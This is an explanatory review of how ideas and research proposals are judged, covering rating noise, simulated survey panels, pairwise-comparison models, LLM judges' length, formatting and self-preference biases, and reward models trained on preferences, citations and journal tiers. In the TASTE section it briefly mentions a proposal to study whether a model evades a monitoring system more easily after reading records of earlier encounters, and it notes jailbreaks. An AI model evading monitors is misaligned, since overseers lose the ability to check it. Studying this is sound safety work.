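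The rewriting also shows how noisy such ratings are. No rater saw both versions of an idea, and the two versions' scores had a correlation of only 0.53. This noise affects students' and GPT-4's ideas alike, so it can't explain GPT-4's lead. But an idea at the top of a list of 400 has probably had some luck with its 20 raters, so a company would be wise to show the top 40 to a new panel before manufacturing any of them. Rating ideas one at a time also hides repetition. GPT-4's ideas resembled one another more than the students' did, and a tenth adjustable laptop stand adds little to a list that already has nine, however well people rate it.

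Nobody made and sold these products, so the experiment compares what people said about descriptions of them. A later section covers how ratings change once somebody has carried out an idea.

### Simulated consumers

Even 20 raters per idea become expensive when a generator produces thousands of ideas. Several companies now sell answers from language models that play the part of consumers. Maier, Rismal and colleagues tested this method on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human answers (*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, 2025). They gave a model a person's age, income and similar details, showed it the product, and asked how likely that person would be to buy it.

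When the team asked for a number from 1 to 5, the models nearly always answered 3, while most real people had answered 4 or 5. So the team let the model write a sentence or two instead. A program then compared the embedding of this text with those of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and gave more weight to the points whose statements were closer. This produced a realistic spread of answers. To see whether it also ranked the products correctly, the team calculated:

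attainment = correlation of simulated with human averages / correlation between two halves of the human panel

The best setups reached about 90% attainment, meaning that their correlation with people was about 90% of the correlation between two halves of the human panel. If the two halves correlated at 0.7, for example, a simulated panel with 90% attainment would correlate with people at 0.63. Dividing by the correlation between the halves allows for noise in the human ratings, but 90% attainment does not mean 90% accuracy or 90% of the best possible result. A simulation with no noise of its own could match one half of the panel better than the other half does.

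Realistic answers were a poor sign of a useful panel. When the team left out the personal details, one model's spread of answers came even closer to the human one, but its attainment fell from 92% to 50%. Its answers had become uniformly positive, much like those of the real consumers, and hardly differed between products. A company that checked only whether the simulated answers looked human would have chosen the worse version.

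Two of the nine researchers worked for Colgate-Palmolive and the other seven for PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and their benchmark was what people said they would buy. The products were also of a familiar kind, and simulated answers may be less accurate for new ideas. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, cite work by Morris and colleagues in which simulated answers came within about 4 percentage points of the human result on a question that pollsters often ask, but were off by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration.

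Simulations of particular people do worse. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, had it impersonate that person in 19 new studies, and compared its responses with the person's own. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation was 0.20. The impersonations were 74.8% accurate, but a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

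Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, offer the explanation that models match the typical answer for a profile better than they match the particular person's answer. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the profile of one participant in a European survey, and asked them 15 questions about attitudes. The two models' answers had correlations of 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with that profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the particular person's answers. Real people's answers had a correlation of only 0.44 with the typical answer, because people are less predictable than their profiles suggest. Asking the same model again didn't help much, since the variation between runs was only 12% of the individual variation missing from the models' answers.

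This matters most for products that a few people badly want. Suppose one parent in ten would pay a very high price for a pram that folds with one hand, and the other nine don't care. If ten simulated parents all give the typical parent's answer, the panel may show only mild interest. Suchecki and Florès think simulated respondents are suitable for early exploration, testing questionnaires and comparing broad groups, but not for studying differences within a group.

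Tigre and Souto separate two errors in a simulated panel that a company might confuse. The panel may contain the wrong people, such as too many young city dwellers, or it may contain the right people giving the wrong answers. Giving the city dwellers less weight fixes only the first error. Tigre and Souto argue that a company needs some human answers to the question it is actually asking before it can trust a panel. The company could collect these for a small sample of its ideas and use the simulation on the rest only if the human and simulated answers agree on the sample.

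### Comparisons instead of scores

One judge's 3 may be another's 4. The difference disappears if each judge only has to say which of two ideas is better, and many people find that easier anyway. The *Bradley–Terry model*, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns such choices into scores:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Here sA and sB are the scores of ideas A and B. If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. With a lead of 1 it wins 73% of the time, and with a lead of 2 it wins 88%.

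Suppose a village library can afford one of three changes: lending tools, opening late on Thursdays, or buying new chairs. Twenty members compare the changes two at a time.

| Comparison | Votes | Share for the first | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools or late opening | 15 to 5 | 75% | 70% |
| Late opening or chairs | 12 to 8 | 60% | 55% |
| Tools or chairs | 14 to 6 | 70% | 75% |

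A program can start with all the scores at 0, which predicts that each idea will win 20 of its 40 votes. But tools won 29, late opening 17 and chairs 14. The program raises the score for tools, lowers the other two, and keeps adjusting until the predicted totals match the real ones. With the score for chairs set to 0, late opening ends up at 0.22 and tools at 1.08.

No set of scores fits all three votes exactly. Tools beat late opening by 3 to 1 and late opening beat chairs by 1.5 to 1, so under the model tools should beat chairs by 4.5 to 1, or with 82% of the vote. Only 70% of members chose tools over chairs, so the fitted scores are a compromise. If members preferred tools to late opening, late opening to chairs, and chairs to tools, all by the same margin, the model would give all three the same score, which would show none of these preferences.

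Comparing every pair among 100 ideas would take 4,950 comparisons, but the model can work with far fewer if enough of them link the ideas together. The scores are only relative, so adding 5 to each would change no prediction, and the best of three useless ideas would still rank first. The library could include "spend nothing" as a fourth option and see which ideas people prefer to it.

### TASTE

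Research proposals have no customers, so other researchers usually judge them. In *TASTE*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton looked for a way to get consistent judgements from researchers. The paper tests whether AI models can predict which of two proposals an experienced researcher prefers. All the proposals are for research on AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems.

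The team started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have led to each one. The team added some questions of their own and discarded the weak ones, leaving 45. For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals, and automatic filters, with some human guidance, reduced these to three, for a total of 135 short proposals. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human ones. One proposal was to study whether a model can evade a monitoring system more easily after reading records of its earlier encounters with that system.

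Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four judges for each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (something a full-time safety researcher might propose) and marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

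The team measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Agreement rose from 53% to 68% only when discussion was combined with the confidence filter. Discussion alone did not raise it, and the filter alone raised it only to 59%. Talking can correct a misreading, and a researcher who is still sure after hearing a colleague's objections probably has better grounds for confidence. Discussion also seems to have done more than pool two opinions, because averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement. But the 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is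 at least ±12 points, and the gap between 59% and 68% could easily be due to chance.

For the final test, the team kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. Allowing the two proposals to answer different questions gave many more pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

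The 77% human figure comes from a simulation. For each proposal in a pair, the team drew a score from one of the researchers who had not discussed that proposal with the person who supplied the label. The preferred proposal got the higher score 77% of the time, over the 85 pairs that didn't always tie. Removing different pairs to meet the ten-appearance limit would have given between 70% and 82%. Baig and colleagues also tried the more usual method of using only researchers who had scored both proposals, which gave 83% but covered just 50 pairs. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, so a high score on TASTE partly means predicting that person's taste.

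Agreement also differs from accuracy. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two judges each identify it with probability a, independently of one another, then:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

By this formula, 53% agreement means that each judge is right about 62% of the time, and 77% means about 87%. Although 62% is low, the average of many such judges' verdicts could be quite accurate. But if the judges share a mistake, they will agree more often without being more accurate. Nobody has carried out these proposals to see which were better.

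The 19 AI models scored between 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from guessing, or from Kimi K3's 59% and Grok 4.5's 58%. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length, which suggests that its result was more than luck. Newer models have since been released.

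Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, it scored 31% when it could see the question and 47% when it could not. The models tended to choose whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they, like the researchers, had been told to judge the ideas on their own merits. The comparison with people isn't quite even, because the researchers had talked to a colleague and the models had not. It also covers only the clearest pairs. On ordinary pairs, the researchers' first opinions agreed only slightly more often than chance.

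Low agreement among judges can make a comparison of idea generators meaningless. In a separate exercise without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers preferred machine-written proposals to reworded human ones about half the time. But they also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result might have been the same if one set had been much better.

### What disagreement reveals

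Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The share of disagreements with each cause is approximate, since another reader might have sorted the disagreements differently.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
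| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear text or not knowing earlier work. A clearer proposal or a list of related papers might have prevented many of these, while averaging the scores would only have hidden them. When researchers expect different results, a small experiment can show who is right.

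Experiments can't settle a disagreement about what matters. In one discussion, two researchers disagreed about a plan to check whether jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, leave traces in the model's behaviour. One liked the plan because it was simple and other work could build on it, but the other found it unoriginal. By the end they understood each other well, and both kept their rankings. Averaging their scores would hide a choice that whoever is paying for the research should make. The earlier section on whose benefit counts describes ways to make it.

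New ideas attract more disagreement than familiar ones. The University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas* describes five studies by Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot. In one, participants rated the value of 500 business pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank*, the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel of 1,088. Their ratings varied more for the novel pitches. Festival audiences also disagreed more about unusual films, even though many of the viewers were critics or worked in the industry. People in the studies took mixed reviews as a bad sign and withdrew their support, although new ideas should be expected to get them.

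Whether judges also mark novelty down on average seems to depend on who they are. In *We already knew there's a bias against creativity*, Swift mentions a 2011 Cornell University study in which even people who said they wanted creative ideas associated them with words like "poison". But in the experiment with students and GPT-4, novelty was almost uncorrelated with purchase intent (−0.08). The TASTE researchers, by contrast, tended to prefer the proposals that language models rated as more novel (correlations between 0.36 and 0.51), which is unsurprising because researchers, unlike shoppers, get credit for novelty.

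A divisive idea can also have the same average score as a mediocre one. If four judges each give one idea 5 out of 10 and give another 9, 8, 2 and 1, both average 5. A company that can test both cheaply and drop whichever fails should probably start with the second, because it has a better chance of being excellent. A hospital that must adopt one of them for every patient has reason to be more careful about the second.

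When people judge an idea, it helps to know what each of them is comparing it with. Johnson led a US Army unit that searched for roadside bombs in Afghanistan in 2010. The army's detection equipment worked well in Iraq, where bombs often contained metal, but poorly on homemade explosives buried in dirt roads. Johnson proposed that soldiers get out of their armoured vehicles and look for signs of digging. Some colleagues called the plan brilliant, and others doubted that Johnson would survive two weeks. Many of the doubters were thinking of Iraq, where the plan would have been terrible. Asking each colleague where they had served would have been more useful than counting how many supported the plan.

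## Training AI models to judge ideas

Suppose a railway company has 3,000 suggestions from passengers and nobody with time to read them. It could describe to a general language model what makes a suggestion good and ask for scores, which requires no training data. It could have a few hundred passengers compare suggestions two at a time, then train a reward model on their choices. This captures what passengers want, but somebody has to collect the comparisons. Or it could train a model on which suggestions it adopted in earlier years. The company already has those records, but the model will also learn the company's habits. If managers have always liked new uniforms and avoided suggestions about toilets, the model will do the same.

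### Prompting a general model

A prompted judge's performance depends heavily on the model and the ideas being judged. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, including novelty, importance and soundness, without knowing which system had produced each idea. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. Scores from GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, correlated with the experts' at 0.59, while scores from the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B correlated at 0.43. Soundness was the hardest quality to agree on for both people and models.

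As with the simulated consumers, a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. If each expert's score is a shared view plus random noise, and two experts correlate at 0.57, a judge that knew the shared view exactly would correlate with one expert at √0.57, or about 0.75. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with a background in computing or AI compared write-ups of automated research. They agreed with one another 58% of the time and with an LLM judge 68% of the time, though the margin of error on the 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

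Other tests were less encouraging. For *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons of machine-written research ideas from 105 computer scientists. The best of 14 prompted models agreed with the scientists on overall quality 72.6% of the time, and most were below 70%. The models had particular trouble telling which ideas were feasible. On the safety proposals that Baig and colleagues used for TASTE, the best model reached only 60%.

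The largest test, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), had the worst results. In it, 26 language models proposed hypotheses for puzzles from recent preprints, and the preprints' authors rated the hypotheses from 1 to 9. The ratings of models prompted to judge the hypotheses never had a correlation above 0.35 with the authors' ratings on any quality. The judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the authors gave weak ideas low ratings. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. These judges were older than GPT-6 Astra, which may account for part of the difference. Authors also know things about their puzzles that abstracts don't mention, such as what has already failed in the laboratory.

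Examples in the prompt may help a judge use the whole scale. *Evaluating Creative Output With Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that GPT-4 reached moderate agreement with experts only when its prompt included an evaluation framework and sample ideas of varying quality. The railway company could include ten old suggestions, ranging from terrible to excellent, with their scores.

### Order, length and style

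A judge may also respond to things that have nothing to do with the idea. *Order bias* is a preference for an option because of its position, *length bias* is a preference for longer text, and *self-preference*, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines it, is a tendency to favour one's own output over that of other models. For *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five older models pairs of answers that a fair judge would call a tie, and calculated:

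bias = share of verdicts for the suspect option − share of verdicts for the other

A judge has a length bias of 0.40 if it picks the longer answer 60% of the time, picks the shorter one 20% of the time, and otherwise declares a tie. "Formatting" in the table means a preference for text with headings, bold type and lists over plain prose with the same content. Order bias was at most 0.04 in all five models, but the length and formatting biases were much larger.

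| Judge | Length bias | Formatting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 |

Formatted text might be easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A passenger who sends the railway a bulleted list would therefore have an unfair advantage over one who writes a letter. The railway could remove this advantage by putting all suggestions into the same plain format before judging them.

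Order may still matter for other judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of models that judge images as well as text, found that some were much more sensitive to order than others, and that length affected them even more. The usual remedy for order bias is to ask twice with the options swapped and count a changed verdict as a tie. When Soumik combined this with a list of criteria and step-by-step reasoning, agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those gains were on ordinary chatbot answers, and the method doubles the number of model calls.

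*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains that self-preference is harder to measure because a model may prefer its own text when that text really is better. Bao and colleagues found a broader preference for machine-written ideas. DeepSeek R1 gave machine-written hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the scientists' own 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36, respectively. The experts' ratings did not support these gaps.

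The maker of a test can have a stake in the result too. For *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 briefs based on award-winning posters, packaging, books and other designs, and had six image models respond to them. They then used one model to score each result and each original separately. All six image models scored below the award winners for originality, which at least agrees with the juries that gave the awards. Only ArtArk scored higher than the winners overall. The team's code is in a repository under ArtArk's name, so a panel of independent designers needs to confirm the overall ranking.

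### Ranking ideas in a tournament

Comparing two ideas avoids the problem of a judge giving every idea the same score. In Bao and colleagues' study, models prompted to judge novelty did little better than chance when they scored ideas one at a time, and reached 53% to 61% accuracy when they compared pairs directly. Their choices still changed when the researchers rephrased the question in a logically equivalent way.

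Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and refine hypotheses, uses comparisons of this kind to rank its hypotheses in a tournament. The ratings come from the Elo system, which chess players use. Before each match, the expected result for A is:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After the match, A's rating changes:

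new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

K sets how far one match can move a rating. If K is 32 and two hypotheses both have 1,200 points, the winner rises to 1,216 and the loser falls to 1,184. A hypothesis with 1,200 points that beats one with 1,400 gains 24 points, because its expected result was only 0.24. This method is the Bradley–Terry model from the previous section on another scale, with the scores updated after every match instead of fitted all at once.

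Chen, Zhao and colleagues converted their experts' votes into Elo ratings to compare idea generators. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 1,099.5 by itself and 1,276.5 with the AI-Researcher framework, which organises how the model develops a proposal. That 177-point difference gives the combination an expected score of about 0.73 against the model alone. The other four frameworks they tried made the model's ideas worse. Experts could vote "Both Bad", but the main ranking counted this as a draw, so a high rating doesn't mean that the ideas were worth carrying out.

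The railway company could give each of its 3,000 suggestions ten matches, which takes 15,000 matches because each one compares two suggestions. It could then run more matches among the top-ranked suggestions, where mistakes matter most. But if the judge is biased toward bulleted lists, extra matches will only make the company more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Training on preference pairs

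To make a reward model, developers usually start with an existing language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that produces a single number, the idea's score. The model scores both ideas in a preference pair, and a formula called the *loss* measures how badly the scores fit the label:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))))

Here s₁ is the score of the preferred idea and s₂ the score of the other. The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred idea wins. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred idea is 2 points ahead, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred idea is 2 points behind. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the average loss, then repeats this with more pairs. The model changes most in response to pairs where it scored the wrong idea much higher, and hardly at all in response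 to pairs it already gets right by a wide margin. The trained model can score ideas that nobody has compared.

Bao and colleagues trained such a model on their scientists' ratings. They paired two ideas only if the same scientist had rated both, and added a margin that grew with the difference between the two ratings. A common way to do this is to subtract the margin from s₁ − s₂ in the loss, so that ideas rated 9 and 2 need a larger difference in score than ideas rated 6 and 5 to reach the same loss.

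A model based on the fairly small Qwen3-14B did up to 27% better than leading judge models. It matched scientists' preferences more closely than reviewers matched one another's. A single model trained to judge novelty, feasibility and probability of being true did as well as a separate model for each. A model trained on just one of these qualities was poor at judging the other two, so developers need to collect labels for the quality they want judged.

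The choice of label can also bias a reward model towards familiar ideas. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and their willingness was more than twice as strongly linked to a hypothesis's probability of being true as to its novelty. A reward model trained on willingness to pursue would give higher scores to safe ideas close to its raters' existing work. That may suit a laboratory choosing its next experiment, but a funder looking for neglected subjects would want different labels.

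### Training on citations

The ratings in that study came from thousands of scientists, but published papers already have citation counts. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used these to teach a model *research taste*, the ability to tell which research is worth pursuing. From 2.1 million arXiv papers they built 720,341 pairs. The two papers in a pair came from the same field and about the same time, and one had significantly more citations. The model saw titles, abstracts and dates, and learned in four steps:

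1. It wrote several answers for a pair, each with some reasoning and a choice.
2. An answer earned 1 if it chose the paper with more citations, and 0 otherwise.
3. A program subtracted the average reward for that pair and divided by the standard deviation.
4. The program made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the model could move from its starting point.

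If six of eight answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right, the model learns nothing from that pair. This judge writes an argument and then picks one of the two papers, unlike a reward model that gives each idea a single score.

Tong and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pairs, showing each pair in both orders and counting the answer as correct only if the judge was right both times. A judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first paper would score 0. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% afterwards, so some of its improvement came from learning to ignore the order.

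| Judge | Computer science | Mathematics | Physics | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 73.4% | 79.9% | 64.4% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 83.5% | 89.7% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 84.8% | 77.4% | 81.6% |

Training brought the model, which a university can run on its own computers, level with GPT-5.4, a leading commercial model. Its overall lead of 1.1 points could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 was still better in computer science. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training data, the trained model scored 83.1%, up from 71.7% before training. The gains remained when the team used only papers published after the original models' release, so the models can't have memorized how those papers fared. All these tests leave out pairs with similar citation counts, which would probably be harder to judge.

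Then Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train a generator. The generator read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and wrote several ideas for follow-up research. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea earned its win rate:

reward = number of wins / (number of ideas − 1)

Comparing each pair of five ideas takes ten comparisons, and an idea that wins three of its four gets a score of 0.75. The program then adjusted the generator the same way it had adjusted the judge, using 4,000 papers as starting points.

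Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged the results by majority vote. They preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time when the starting papers came from later months. But a generator trained with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model as its judge also won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time. Most of the improvement over 50% therefore did not require training on citations.

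The trained generator also won 54.2% of its contests against the three judging models' own ideas, up from 30.3% before training. Any bias the judges had toward their own ideas would have lowered its win rate. But as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, no person judged or carried out any of these ideas. The generator may have learned to propose better research, or to write in a way that language models rate highly. A later section describes what can happen when developers train a generator too hard to score well with its judge.

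### Training on journal tiers

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, argue that a model that judges ideas should learn from which journal accepted the work rather than from citations. Citations take years to build up, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and don't exist yet when a reviewer has to decide whether an idea deserves attention.

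Researchers reduced each article to a short pitch with its research question and theory, removing the methods, results, authors and journal. Experts sorted the journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". The researchers then trained existing language models to predict the journal's tier from the pitch alone. In management, the training set had 4,479 pitches and the test set had 120 from later articles, 30 in each tier.

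| Judge of management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best trained model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| The editors and board members individually, on average | 36.2% |
| 11 frontier models, on average | 31.1% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The human panels were at some disadvantage because each pitch got only about three ratings from the editors and board members. Their score of 41.6% also excludes 31 pitches on which the vote was tied. In the other fields, the best trained models scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology.

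Much of the reason the frontier models scored only 31.1% was where they drew the lines between tiers. Six of the 11 never called any pitch "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier. When Gong and colleagues asked models which of two management pitches came from the higher tier, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%. A trained version of GPT-4.1 reached 84.3%, up from 76.0% before training. The trained models' advantage is therefore much smaller when the task is to rank ideas rather than assign them to tiers. The editors similarly hardly agreed at all on exact tiers but agreed moderately on the order.

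Gong and colleagues also rewarded a model for reasoning that led to the right tier, much as Tong and colleagues had done with citations. The model scored only 40.3%. Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgement is hard to put into words, so models learn it better from examples than from arguments. That is possible, but they tried only one version of the method, in one field.

The trained models' confidence also matched their accuracy fairly well. A judge is well *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration error is measured by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If half of a judge's answers have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% for both, its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The best-calibrated trained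 model averaged 0.092 across the eight fields, while GPT-5.5 averaged 0.626. GPT-5.5 was right only about 32% of the time, so its average confidence must have been around 95%.

Good calibration lets an organisation split the work between a model and people. For the tenth of pitches they were most confident about, the trained models named the right tier 94.6% of the time on average, with accuracy ranging from 81.7% in political science to 100% in psychology. Gong and colleagues propose letting the model sort such clear cases and sending the rest to reviewers. In management, however, average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by only 0.067, the smallest gap in any field. The confidence also refers to the journal tier, so a model could correctly predict, with high confidence, that a top journal would accept a study that nobody will ever use.

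### Resemblance to what researchers did next

What researchers choose to work on is also evidence of their taste. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and asked them for research proposals. The team then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers people published in those areas between January and August 2026.

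They matched the proposals and the papers in two ways. Citation matching divides the number of references that two documents share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If a paper and a proposal each cite 20 works and share 5, the overlap is 5/35, or 0.14. The program finds the closest proposal for each paper and the closest paper for each proposal, averages the overlaps in each direction, and combines the two averages so that the score is high only if both are high. A set of proposals that all copy one small area of the field therefore scores badly.

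For idea matching, a language model summarised every document in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. The program found the five most similar proposals for each paper, and another model checked whether any of them agreed with the paper on each part. Unusual agreements counted for more:

weight = −log₂(p)

Here p is the share of human-written papers that match another one on that part. If half the papers share a motivation with another paper, the weight is 1. If one in sixteen shares an approach with another, the weight is 4.

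On average, the agents reached about 26% of the human level on citation matching and 18% on idea matching. The human level is how well the 2026 papers matched one another, which was only 11% to 14% for ideas, so the agents matched about 2% of the weighted parts of human ideas. Making the sets of proposals up to 17 times larger helped little. The six models tested were mostly small or cheap, so stronger ones may do better.

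An unmatched proposal could still be a good idea that the field has overlooked. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Half of each group had a match in the other group. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

| | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a match | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
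| Papers without a match | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Proposals with a match | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Proposals without a match | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. The scores for expected success support this, but matched and unmatched proposals received nearly the same overall ratings, and each group had only 48 proposals. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals were machine-written, which may have lowered the scores. Papers without a match did about as well as the others, so a lack of resemblance does not in itself make an idea weak.

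The results for individual models are a stronger reason to doubt that idea matching is a good way to choose between models. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got the highest rating, 46.9, despite having some of the lowest idea matching.

### Choosing questions and designing studies

The agents in *IdeaTaste* agreed with researchers about problems much more often than about methods. In one case, both looked for a way to help AI models that simulate an environment adapt when that environment changes. The researchers updated a small add-on to the model, while one agent's proposal left the model unchanged and had it look up stored observations. Either method might work, so a mismatch doesn't show that the proposed method is bad.

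Two tests that judged the quality of methods directly had much better results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight fixed problems in AI research and measured how much computing power their experiments needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37.

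In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (November 2026) tested research questions and study designs separately. For their benchmark, SnyderBench, they gave 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading researcher of American politics, and asked the models to propose studies in that field. PhD candidates and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing the source of either. They chose which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

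GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the models released from January 2026 onwards won more often than they lost. 杨 (2026), in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a Chinese news report on the results, says OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93% of the design comparisons. None of OpenAI's models won more than half of the comparisons on the question itself, and only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder. This may be partly because models produce a narrow range of ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found that 47% to 64% of machine-written ideas set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in human papers.

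Hall and Myers also report that their human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. They wonder whether question quality in political science is too vague to be a useful target, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. The grading was blind, so the second explanation works only if the graders could guess which questions came from a person. Vagueness alone doesn't explain the results well either, because random disagreement would push win rates towards 50%, and most models did worse than that. Some of the graders, human or AI, apparently shared a preference for Snyder's questions. Snyder's papers were also a hard comparison because Hall and Myers had picked highly cited ones.

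### Value or fashion

A paper on a popular subject gets more citations because more people write papers that could cite it. Prestigious journals also favour certain subjects and theories, and an idea's resemblance to the next year's papers largely measures how fashionable it is. A judge trained on such records may learn what researchers like to talk about instead of what benefits people.

Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same field and period, which removes the advantage of a large or old field. They also tested 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter and specialism, and 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy on these pairs by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge had learned more than to recognise famous laboratories or popular topics. Training also raised its accuracy at predicting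 reviewers' scores at the conference ICLR from 76.8% to 88.5%, and at predicting which papers got more attention online from 78.1% to 86.3%.

The result for online attention is weak evidence that the judge learned more than what is fashionable, because a judge that had learned only that would improve there too. The ICLR result is better evidence because reviewers have to look for errors, although they follow the same trends as everyone else. Success on papers from 2025 doesn't rule out fashion either, since a fashion can easily last a year or two.

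Gong and colleagues ran a test over a longer period, training a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and testing it on articles published after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. It therefore kept about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing, and the smaller training set may explain some of the loss. This means that what the model learned was mostly not a passing trend, though it could still be a lasting prejudice. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit journals' documented preference for small advances and dominant theories.

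Zhong and colleagues reply that reviewers expected the proposals that resembled no human paper to be less successful. But those reviewers belong to the community whose taste is in question, and their forecasts of success are another proxy for an idea's value.

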